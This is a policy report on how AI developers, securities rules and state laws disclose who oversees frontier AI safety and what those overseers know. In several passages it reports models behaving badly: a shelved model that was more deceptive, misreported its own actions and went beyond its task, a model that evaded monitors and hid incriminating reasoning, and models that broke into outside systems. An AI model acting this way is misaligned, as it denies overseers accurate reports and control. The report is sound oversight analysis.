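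The review has not yet changed the rules on expertise. Companies must still describe their managers' cybersecurity expertise but need not identify experts on their boards. The main proposals so far concern other subjects, such as how often companies report. One that the SEC (2026) published on 13 November concerns what companies disclose about executives' pay. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final versions of some significant rules in early 2027 and doubts that all of them will outlast the current administration.

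The SEC seems unlikely to revive Item 407(j) under Atkins, who wants to leave standards of corporate governance to the states. In 2023 the SEC defended its cybersecurity rules by arguing that Congress had given it intentionally broad powers over disclosure. It adopted Item 106 and the 2009 rule on directors' qualifications under those powers, so it can amend or repeal both. It cannot abolish the disclosure of financial experts in the same way, because Congress required that disclosure by statute.

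Investors may also find it harder to obtain such disclosures themselves. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals to a vote through the company's proxy statement. The agency now believes the rule exceeds its authority, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). If the SEC rescinds the rule, a shareholder who wants a vote on publishing directors' expertise in cybersecurity or AI will have to rely on state law and the company's own rules.

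## What AI developers have said about their safety bodies, 2023 to 2026

None of the US securities rules described so far requires a company to disclose expertise in AI safety, so outsiders know the members of safety oversight bodies mostly from announcements whose contents the developers chose. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most. Their announcements show that OpenAI's committee has gained a second AI safety specialist since it became independent of management, while Anthropic's trust has lost its only one.

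### OpenAI's committee in 2024

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training a new frontier model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other members were the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight). OpenAI called these five employees "technical and policy experts" and gave their job titles but no biographies. It also promised to consult outsiders, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

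More than half of the committee's nine members were OpenAI employees who could certainly have followed a technical report. But the committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, many of which these employees ran. They also worked for Altman, who sat on the committee too.

Two more directors joined during the review: Paul Nakasone, a retired general, in June and Zico Kolter in August. OpenAI (2024) presented Kolter's appointment as adding "expertise in AI safety and alignment" and described the training and research behind it. He had a doctorate from Stanford and had spent 12 years at Carnegie Mellon University, where he headed the machine learning department. He had developed ways to guarantee that a model resists inputs designed to fool it. In 2023 his team had shown that a program could automatically find ways around the safeguards of large language models, the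 kind behind chatbots.

Readers can see how this biography relates to the committee's work, because someone who has broken a model's safeguards knows what a company should have tried before reporting that its own safeguards hold. OpenAI also listed Kolter's posts at the engineering company Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. The Gray Swan post is relevant to his independence as well as his expertise, because AI developers are natural customers for such a company. OpenAI's board disclosed less than a US board does about a financial expert, since it published no definition of AI safety expertise and no finding that Kolter met one.

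In September 2024 the SSC became an independent committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed the new members but did not mention that anyone had left, so readers had to compare it with the earlier announcements or rely on the press. The next day, Morris (2024) reported Altman's departure under the headline *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

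The new committee was more independent, but Kolter was the only one of its four members with a career in machine learning research. OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments and regular contact with its safety and security teams. Members can learn from these, but those who can't judge the evidence themselves have to trust the people they oversee.

OpenAI's one-line descriptions also left out relevant experience. The September announcement described Nakasone only as a retired US Army general, although he had run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Those jobs are far more relevant than his rank to whether he can judge how well a company protects its models from theft. OpenAI had described his cybersecurity background when he joined the board in June. None of the four descriptions mentioned biology or safety work in another hazardous industry.

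### Paul Christiano's appointment and recusals

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, would join its board and the SSC. He would also attend the for-profit company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He also founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. At the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor, he worked on evaluating frontier models, including for capabilities that affect national security.

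An outsider can tell from this that Christiano knows machine learning and alignment, and that he has worked on the kind of test whose results reach the SSC. But the Foundation named only one other committee member, Kolter. It also left out that Christiano had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is probably some of the most relevant experience anyone could have for a body like the SSC.

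Christiano kept his government post as a senior technical adviser. The Foundation disclosed in a footnote that in this role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Without the wider recusal, an OpenAI director could have helped the government test competitors' models. The recusals do not limit what he does on the SSC, but they will make him less useful to it as his knowledge of government testing gradually goes out of date.

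His independence from OpenAI is a separate matter. He left the company's staff five years before joining the board, and American stock exchanges generally stop treating past employment as a bar to a director's independence after three years. An outsider would still want to know whether he has any financial interest left from that time.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said much more about how he might use his position. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and cautioned that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Biographies rarely include views like these. If OpenAI later trains or releases a model in circumstances he has publicly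 called too dangerous, outsiders will at least know what to ask him.

Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thought the rest of the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard by which even an excellent biography counts for little. A company can benefit from a respected member's reputation whether or not it takes that member's advice, and Christiano was asking people not to give OpenAI that benefit.

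His standard is hard to apply to a committee that works in private. It also cannot mean waiting for final results, because the loss of control he fears would be permanent. Outsiders would need to see earlier behaviour that shows whether a developer is careful. He said developers can, for example, publish evidence about the risks and how well their protections work, slow development when necessary, and work towards shared safety standards.

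Some evidence of this kind may come from the four organisations that OpenAI brought in as embedded assessors in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

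The assessors will examine models and safeguards, not the SSC, but their reports could still reveal something about it. If METR publicly reported that OpenAI's monitoring was weak and the company released a model anyway, outsiders could ask the SSC's members why they had not delayed the launch. Outsiders can't form such a specific question from members' biographies alone.

### The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

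Nine people have served on the LTBT since Anthropic announced it in September 2023. Five of them have left.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
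| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the Supreme Court of California | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
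| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 | |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to take a job at the government's AI safety institute. Both reasons reflect well on the rules about conflicts of interest. Cuéllar's departure is more awkward. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that he left after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions, but an outsider would want to know when he and Anthropic began to discuss the job.

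Anthropic's biographies of new trustees are fairly long. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) described his work in courts, universities and three presidential administrations. It also said he had helped lead a California working group on frontier AI models and served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research, so readers can see how a lawyer came to know something about AI. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic listed his research on banks and financial crises, his eight years at the Federal Reserve and his Nobel Prize, and said he would help it study how AI is changing the economy.

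### A trust without an AI safety specialist

One criticism of the LTBT is that it has lost its AI safety specialists, and Anthropic's own descriptions support this. The company listed AI safety among its first trustees' fields of expertise. When it introduced Bernanke in 2026, the list was global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and no longer included AI safety.

Christiano was the only founding trustee who had done technical research on alignment, so the loss is small in headcount. Matheny had worked on technology and security policy, and the other three ran charities. But Christiano left in April 2024, and more than two years later none of the four trustees appointed since had a career in AI safety. Stubbs comes closest to being a technical member. He has spent decades drawing conclusions from difficult measurements, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise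 the US government on defence and technology, and has written about whether researchers can reproduce results they obtained with AI. He could probably find weaknesses in the statistics of a safety test, but knowing that a model might behave well only because it has recognised the test takes different experience.

Anthropic argues for a broad mix of backgrounds. When Cuéllar joined, it said that AI will have large consequences beyond technology and business, including for global health, international security and society as a whole. Shah, the trust's chair, said that it needed leaders who understand the economic and political competition that AI is intensifying. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said Stubbs was chosen because he had followed the evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. He is best known for helping to discover that the expansion of the universe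 is accelerating, which few physicists had expected.

This case is stronger for a trust than for a committee that reviews safety tests. Trustees influence the company mostly by choosing directors, such as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. A former judge or central banker may be good at recognising who will stand up to a chief executive. Such people also have standing of their own, and Badolato and colleagues found no clear benefit from expertise on audit committees that lacked such standing.

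That study was about experts with standing, so it isn't evidence that standing can replace expertise. Anthropic says that, besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and executives on critical decisions, particularly about the risks of AI. Trustees without technical knowledge would have to consult someone who understands the subject to give useful advice on whether a model is deceiving its testers, and if they relied on Anthropic's own researchers, their advice would no longer be independent. They may also find it hard to tell a candidate for director who understands safety research from one who merely talks about it well.

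The trustees could answer the criticism while keeping the broad mix. One of the five seats was still vacant after Stubbs joined in October 2026, and an alignment researcher could fill it. Anthropic could also name any outside specialists the trustees consult.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Other developers have disclosed less about who oversees safety, though Google DeepMind comes closest to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 named three internal councils that might review its plans when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. One was the AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks). In April 2025 the company said that Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led this council. It also named the two leaders of another of the three councils, but did not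 publish a full list of members for either council.

Under Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the decision. As a listed company, Microsoft gives its executive officers' names and careers in its securities filings, but a reader can't tell which of them decides about a particular model or who the delegates are. Meta's framework of the same month gave the decision to a "leadership team" without identifying its members. Meta's filings describe its directors and senior executives, but outsiders can only guess which of them belong to this team.

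xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described no committee at all in its framework of August 2025. It planned to make individual employees responsible for particular risks, such as weapons or loss of control, but did not name them. This arrangement could suit disclosure well, since a company could match each person's background to a single risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had not published a comparable policy by December 2025, and no Chinese company was among the twelve whose policies METR compiled.

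The table applies the four levels of disclosure to these bodies. Its entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 documents, and later versions may differ.

| Body | As of | Names | Biographies | Finding that a member is an expert | Evidence of what the body did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SSC | September 2026 | Yes, but spread over several announcements | Full for Kolter and Christiano, one line for the others in the 2024 list | Kolter and Christiano praised as experts, without a definition | Little, such as the fact that it reviewed tests of the o1 model |
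| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | April 2025 | No | No | No | Employees can ask for summaries of its recommendations |
| Anthropic: LTBT | October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Fields of expertise listed for the trustees as a group | Names of directors it chose |
| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | April 2025 | Leader only | Leader's job title | No | No |
| Microsoft: executive officers or their delegates | February 2025 | Officers only | Officers only, in securities filings | No | No |
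| Meta: "leadership team" | February 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| xAI: employees responsible for each risk | August 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek: no policy naming a body | December 2025 | No | No | No | No |

Boards and trusts disclose more than management groups, which are often closest to the technical evidence. OpenAI, for example, named the members of the SSC from the start, but not those of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), who read the test results before anyone on the board does. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI records the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations, with some limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI could therefore use existing records to publish evidence of what the group did.

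OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also makes a little-known body, the directors of an Irish subsidiary, responsible for overseeing serious AI risks for the purposes of European law. The framework does not name the directors or give their qualifications.

Companies have reasons to name fewer managers than directors. Employees did not choose a public role, and opponents of the SEC's cybersecurity rule feared that hackers and foreign governments would target named experts. The same could happen to an engineer who knows a model's weaknesses. These are stronger reasons to withhold names than to withhold qualifications. A company could state, for instance, that two of a group's seven members have worked in biological laboratories and three have tested models for dangerous abilities.

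### What outside raters measure

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety, but the two ratings that cover governance most fully do not measure the overseers' expertise. In a December 2025 study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave the twelve companies' policies overall scores between 8% and 35%, with a median of 20% on risk governance. Their governance criteria concern structures and procedures, so a committee of retired judges could receive the same marks as one of alignment researchers. The criteria include whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, whether people in the company can challenge management, and whether auditors check its work. A company can also earn credit for publishing how its governance is organised.

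The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades each company on evidence that the institute collects. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or lower. On governance, the index mainly covered companies' legal structures and whistleblower policies, and it had no separate indicator for the expertise of safety oversight body members.

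The raters had good reason to leave out expertise. They score published documents, and most developers publish too little about their overseers' backgrounds to compare. Scoring expertise would also require deciding which kinds matter, a question that drew more comments to the SEC than any other part of its financial-expert proposals. But the omission makes the ratings less useful for putting pressure on developers. A developer would gain nothing on either scale by appointing a biologist to its safety committee and explaining why, though it might gain by publishing a clearer organisation chart.

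### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Large developers rarely abandon a launch over safety, so this should have been a good opportunity for outsiders to see a safety oversight body at work.

OpenAI gave a fairly clear account of what was wrong with the model. Citing the Journal's report, Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the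 previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report did not identify.

The explanation came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words that Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted. Jain is an employee, and none of these reports described any part that the SSC had played. At least four sequences of events would fit what OpenAI and the press made public:

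- Jain's team stopped the launch before the model reached the SAG, and the SSC heard about it afterwards.
- The SAG recommended against release and Altman agreed. The SSC had a briefing and raised no objection.
- Managers were undecided until members of the SSC asked about the deception results.
- Managers wanted to go ahead, and the SSC used its power to delay the launch.

In the first two cases, the company's staff deserve the credit, and the episode is almost no evidence of whether the SSC's members are competent. In the third, the members' expertise made a difference. The fourth would be the best evidence so far that the committee has both expertise and authority, but it would also suggest that management had been willing to release a deceptive model. Investors, regulators and the public would want to respond differently to each case.

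Public information doesn't show whether Christiano took part in the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. He had joined the committee less than three weeks before the cancellation, and had warned that training models to earn as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control and cover their tracks. But staff may have found the problems before he arrived, and OpenAI was already under pressure. Two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, another had accessed an Australian health database, and the week before the cancellation the company had announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

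The public also knows little about the SSC's part in the preceding launch. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the main safety findings without mentioning the committee. Some of those findings needed expert judgement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Yet it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

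A specialist would want to know how much of the drop in flags came from better behaviour and how much from behaviour the monitors could no longer see. OpenAI had grounds for thinking the model behaved better, including the model's results on several other alignment tests, and it noted that the evasion had occurred largely when testers asked for it. Kolter could surely have asked the right questions about this, but the overview does not reveal whether anyone on the SSC did.

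OpenAI disclosed more two years earlier, when it confirmed that the SSC had reviewed the evidence on its o1 model. A similar sentence about GPT-6.1 Astra, with the date of the review and whether the committee agreed with management, would have ruled out some of the four possibilities without revealing anything about the model's weaknesses to an attacker.

OpenAI's promises about publication also do not cover cancelled launches. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes to publish test results and its reasons for releasing a model, but only for major deployments. It can therefore publish less about decisions not to launch, where an oversight body is most likely to have made a difference. When OpenAI wrote about GPT-6.1 Astra again in November 2026, it stated only that the SAG may review such decisions and the SSC may oversee them, which fits all four versions of what happened in September.

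## What AI laws and state agreements require, 2025 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the biggest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union has a code of practice on much the same subjects. All four cover both private and listed companies and address internal governance, but none requires a developer to publish who sits on its safety oversight body or what the members know. The most specific public rules about any such body are in agreements that two state attorneys general reached with OpenAI under charity law.

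### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to any "large frontier developer", whether public or private. To qualify, a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that trains such a model but has less revenue is exempt from the main duties, however much money it has raised, but it must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

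SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as deciding which abilities would make a model dangerous and protecting unreleased models from theft. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law is no more specific than that about who should oversee safety. A company could probably comply by writing that senior executives review the test results before each release, without mentioning a committee or its members.

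With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. These summaries describe the model but not the people who approved it.

Some information goes to the state but not to the public. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. These reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

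SB 53 gives directors some information that managers might prefer to keep from them. A large developer must let employees who handle safety risks report dangers anonymously. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. The duty seems to cover only officers and directors, so Anthropic would not have to share the reports with the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

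New York's law closely follows California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's line on governance word for word. But a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which gives the state a better argument against a developer that covers governance in one vague sentence.

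New York also requires private developers to file a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, or did in the previous five years. Listed companies must report only holders of 50% or more. Legislators were evidently willing to make private companies disclose facts about the people behind them, but they required disclosure only of ownership, not of expertise.

The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can consider further "reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to make developers publish their overseers' qualifications without a new statute. The act states that its examples, such as information after an incident, are not a complete list, though a developer might object that qualifications are quite different from them.

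The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It copies California's ten subjects and New York's ownership filing. From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

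### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. A company can show compliance by signing and following a code of practice, or by other means. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

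The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers governance in more depth than the state laws do. It sets out who should have responsibility for systemic risk at each level of a company, including the board in its supervisory role, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The company must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template drawn mainly from this chapter, therefore has headings on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. OpenAI made the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing serious risks, apparently to fill one of these roles.

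The public sees little of this. A company that signs gives its full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It has to publish only summaries, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

The code describes the expertise needed by people who test models. Samwald and colleagues wanted testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Their examples of suitable qualifications include a PhD or recognised publications, having designed a widely used test, and three years' work in a relevant field. The code has no similar list for the directors who receive the test results. Still, the list for testers weakens the objection that AI safety is too new for anyone to define expertise in it.

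| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of the most capable models that sign the code |
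| Public information on governance | Description of "internal governance practices" | The same, "in detail" | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of the framework, where necessary |
| Sent to the regulator, with no duty to publish | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus the main owners | The same as New York | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
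| Overseers' qualifications | Nothing | Nothing, but the state can add publication duties | Nothing, though the auditor must show competence | Nothing, though there are examples for testing teams |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | The same as New York | Commission; under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
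| Unlisted companies | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Frameworks as enforceable promises

In all three states, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it is carrying out the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer that voluntarily includes information about expertise in its framework can be bound by what it wrote.

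Suppose a company's framework promises that a committee with at least one biologist will review every model that might help someone make a weapon. If the biologist resigns and the company releases its next model without finding a replacement, the state's attorney general could sue. The company could instead drop the promise before the release, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This resembles "comply or explain" regulation, except that each company writes its own rules.

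A company that writes its own safety framework has a reason to promise little in it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges test results and safeguards. But Not For Private Gain found in a September 2026 comparison that the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the European code, does not assign the SAG this job. If that is right, OpenAI could bypass the SAG without violating the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

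The fines are too small to explain much caution. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the main duties. Companies probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and the documents that would come out in court.

### What an Illinois audit could test

Under the Illinois law, an outside auditor checks each year whether a large developer has met the framework requirements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

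The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. No other provision in the three state laws comes as close to addressing the quality of safety oversight, but this one doesn't cover whether the people given the job and the power to do it are competent.

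An auditor could nevertheless test claims that a biography can't. Say a developer's framework states that a safety committee, which includes a virologist, reviews the biology tests before every release. From the virologist's biography, an outsider can learn where she trained and what she has published. The auditor can go further and ask for:

- the attendance list, which might show that the virologist missed the meeting about the latest model
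- the papers sent to members, which might turn out to be a two-page summary of a ninety-page test report
- the dates on those papers, since members who received them the evening before had little time to study them
- the committee's questions and the staff's answers, to see whether the answers came before the launch or after it.

The auditor could also compare the two-page summary with the full report to see whether the launch team had left out a bad result. From these records together, the auditor could tell whether the virologist had the time and access to use her expertise. If the company had released the model over her objection, the auditor would also learn something about the committee's authority.

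The audit is limited to compliance with the law's framework requirements, so a claim that appears only in a press release may fall outside it. If the framework says only that "appropriate leaders" review the tests, the auditor has almost nothing to check. The term "senior personnel" may not include outside directors or trustees. The auditor would also have no duty to point out that a committee followed every procedure but made a bad decision because none of its members understood the evidence.

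Readers could be as unsure of the auditors' expertise as they are of the committee's. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience in employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A columnist in The Korea Times (2026) objected that this leaves the job without a licence, a registry or a disciplinary board. In the columnist's view, the large accounting firms know how to audit a company against its stated controls but have yet to combine this with knowledge of frontier models, while specialised AI evaluation labs have the technical depth. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, but the law does not require it to state their qualifications.

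Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. It would be harder to justify redacting a committee member's career history on these grounds than minutes about a weak safeguard. The state may see no more than the public does, because no Illinois body has an explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). However, the law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit.

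### How charity law reached OpenAI

The agreements with OpenAI came about because a charity controlled the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later set up a business under its control, and in 2024 it planned to turn that business into a company it would no longer oversee.

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled one of the world's most valuable AI companies, and a nonprofit's directors can't simply give up an asset like that. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even when the nonprofit was incorporated elsewhere.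 Either attorney general could have gone to court to oppose the recapitalization.

This gave the two states leverage that no AI law had given them. OpenAI first agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general then negotiated conditions for not objecting, and Delaware hired a financial adviser and outside lawyers to examine the deal. California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025. Delaware announced its own the next day. Several of them concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC):

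- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the SSC an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company, but has full observation rights on the company's board.
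- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

These terms cover the committee's authority, its chair's independence and the chair's access to information in far more detail than any of the AI laws, but they don't mention expertise. The California agreement names Zico Kolter as the first chair, but it doesn't require the chair or any other member to know anything about AI. OpenAI has to give notice if it weakens the committee's powers. It is unclear whether it would have to notify either state if it replaced Kolter with someone who had no AI expertise, although Delaware might consider that a significant change in governance.

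The only training the California agreement mentions is yearly instruction on legal duties for directors who sit on both boards. The agreement also allows the attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions, such as a change of control, but not safety decisions.

### What has come of the agreements

The clearest public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had the same effect on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that he described no resistance from the company. OpenAI's announcements lack this sort of evidence, which is useful because a request for more data suggests that someone on the committee saw a gap in what staff had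 provided. But the testimony as quoted does not identify the models or the reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the committee asked for the right things.

Other parts of the agreements are hard to check. OpenAI had to send California the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval, but Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that the company had not published it. Outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". The group also found no public sign that the SSC had its own staff. Staff matter for expertise because a few technical analysts could help part-time members examine evidence for which they would otherwise have to rely on the company. The agreement seems to allow for such analysts, since the company must provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably requires. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes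 Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, as saying "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed", since companies have to publish so little.

The company must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain called for the first report to state when the SSC had delayed models and how large the SSC's resources were, but the agreement does not require either.

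A further condition was that within a year a second director, besides the SSC's chair, should serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet designated one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that month, sits on the nonprofit's board and only observes the company's, as Stokel-Walker notes. He meets the condition as Delaware words it. California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which he was not when OpenAI signed, but the state seems unlikely to object to a new director who does the same job. The condition was about independence, though the director who met it is also an expert.

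States mostly can't use this method with other developers. Anthropic, for example, has no charity above it whose assets a state could protect. Even at OpenAI, the attorneys general had leverage mainly because the company wanted their consent to a major change. They could ask for a term on expertise if OpenAI proposed another such change, but they can't add one on their own because the California agreement is a contract between two parties.

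### Federal plans to override the states

Federal policy so far threatens the state laws more than it adds to them. President Donald Trump's executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration has also called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

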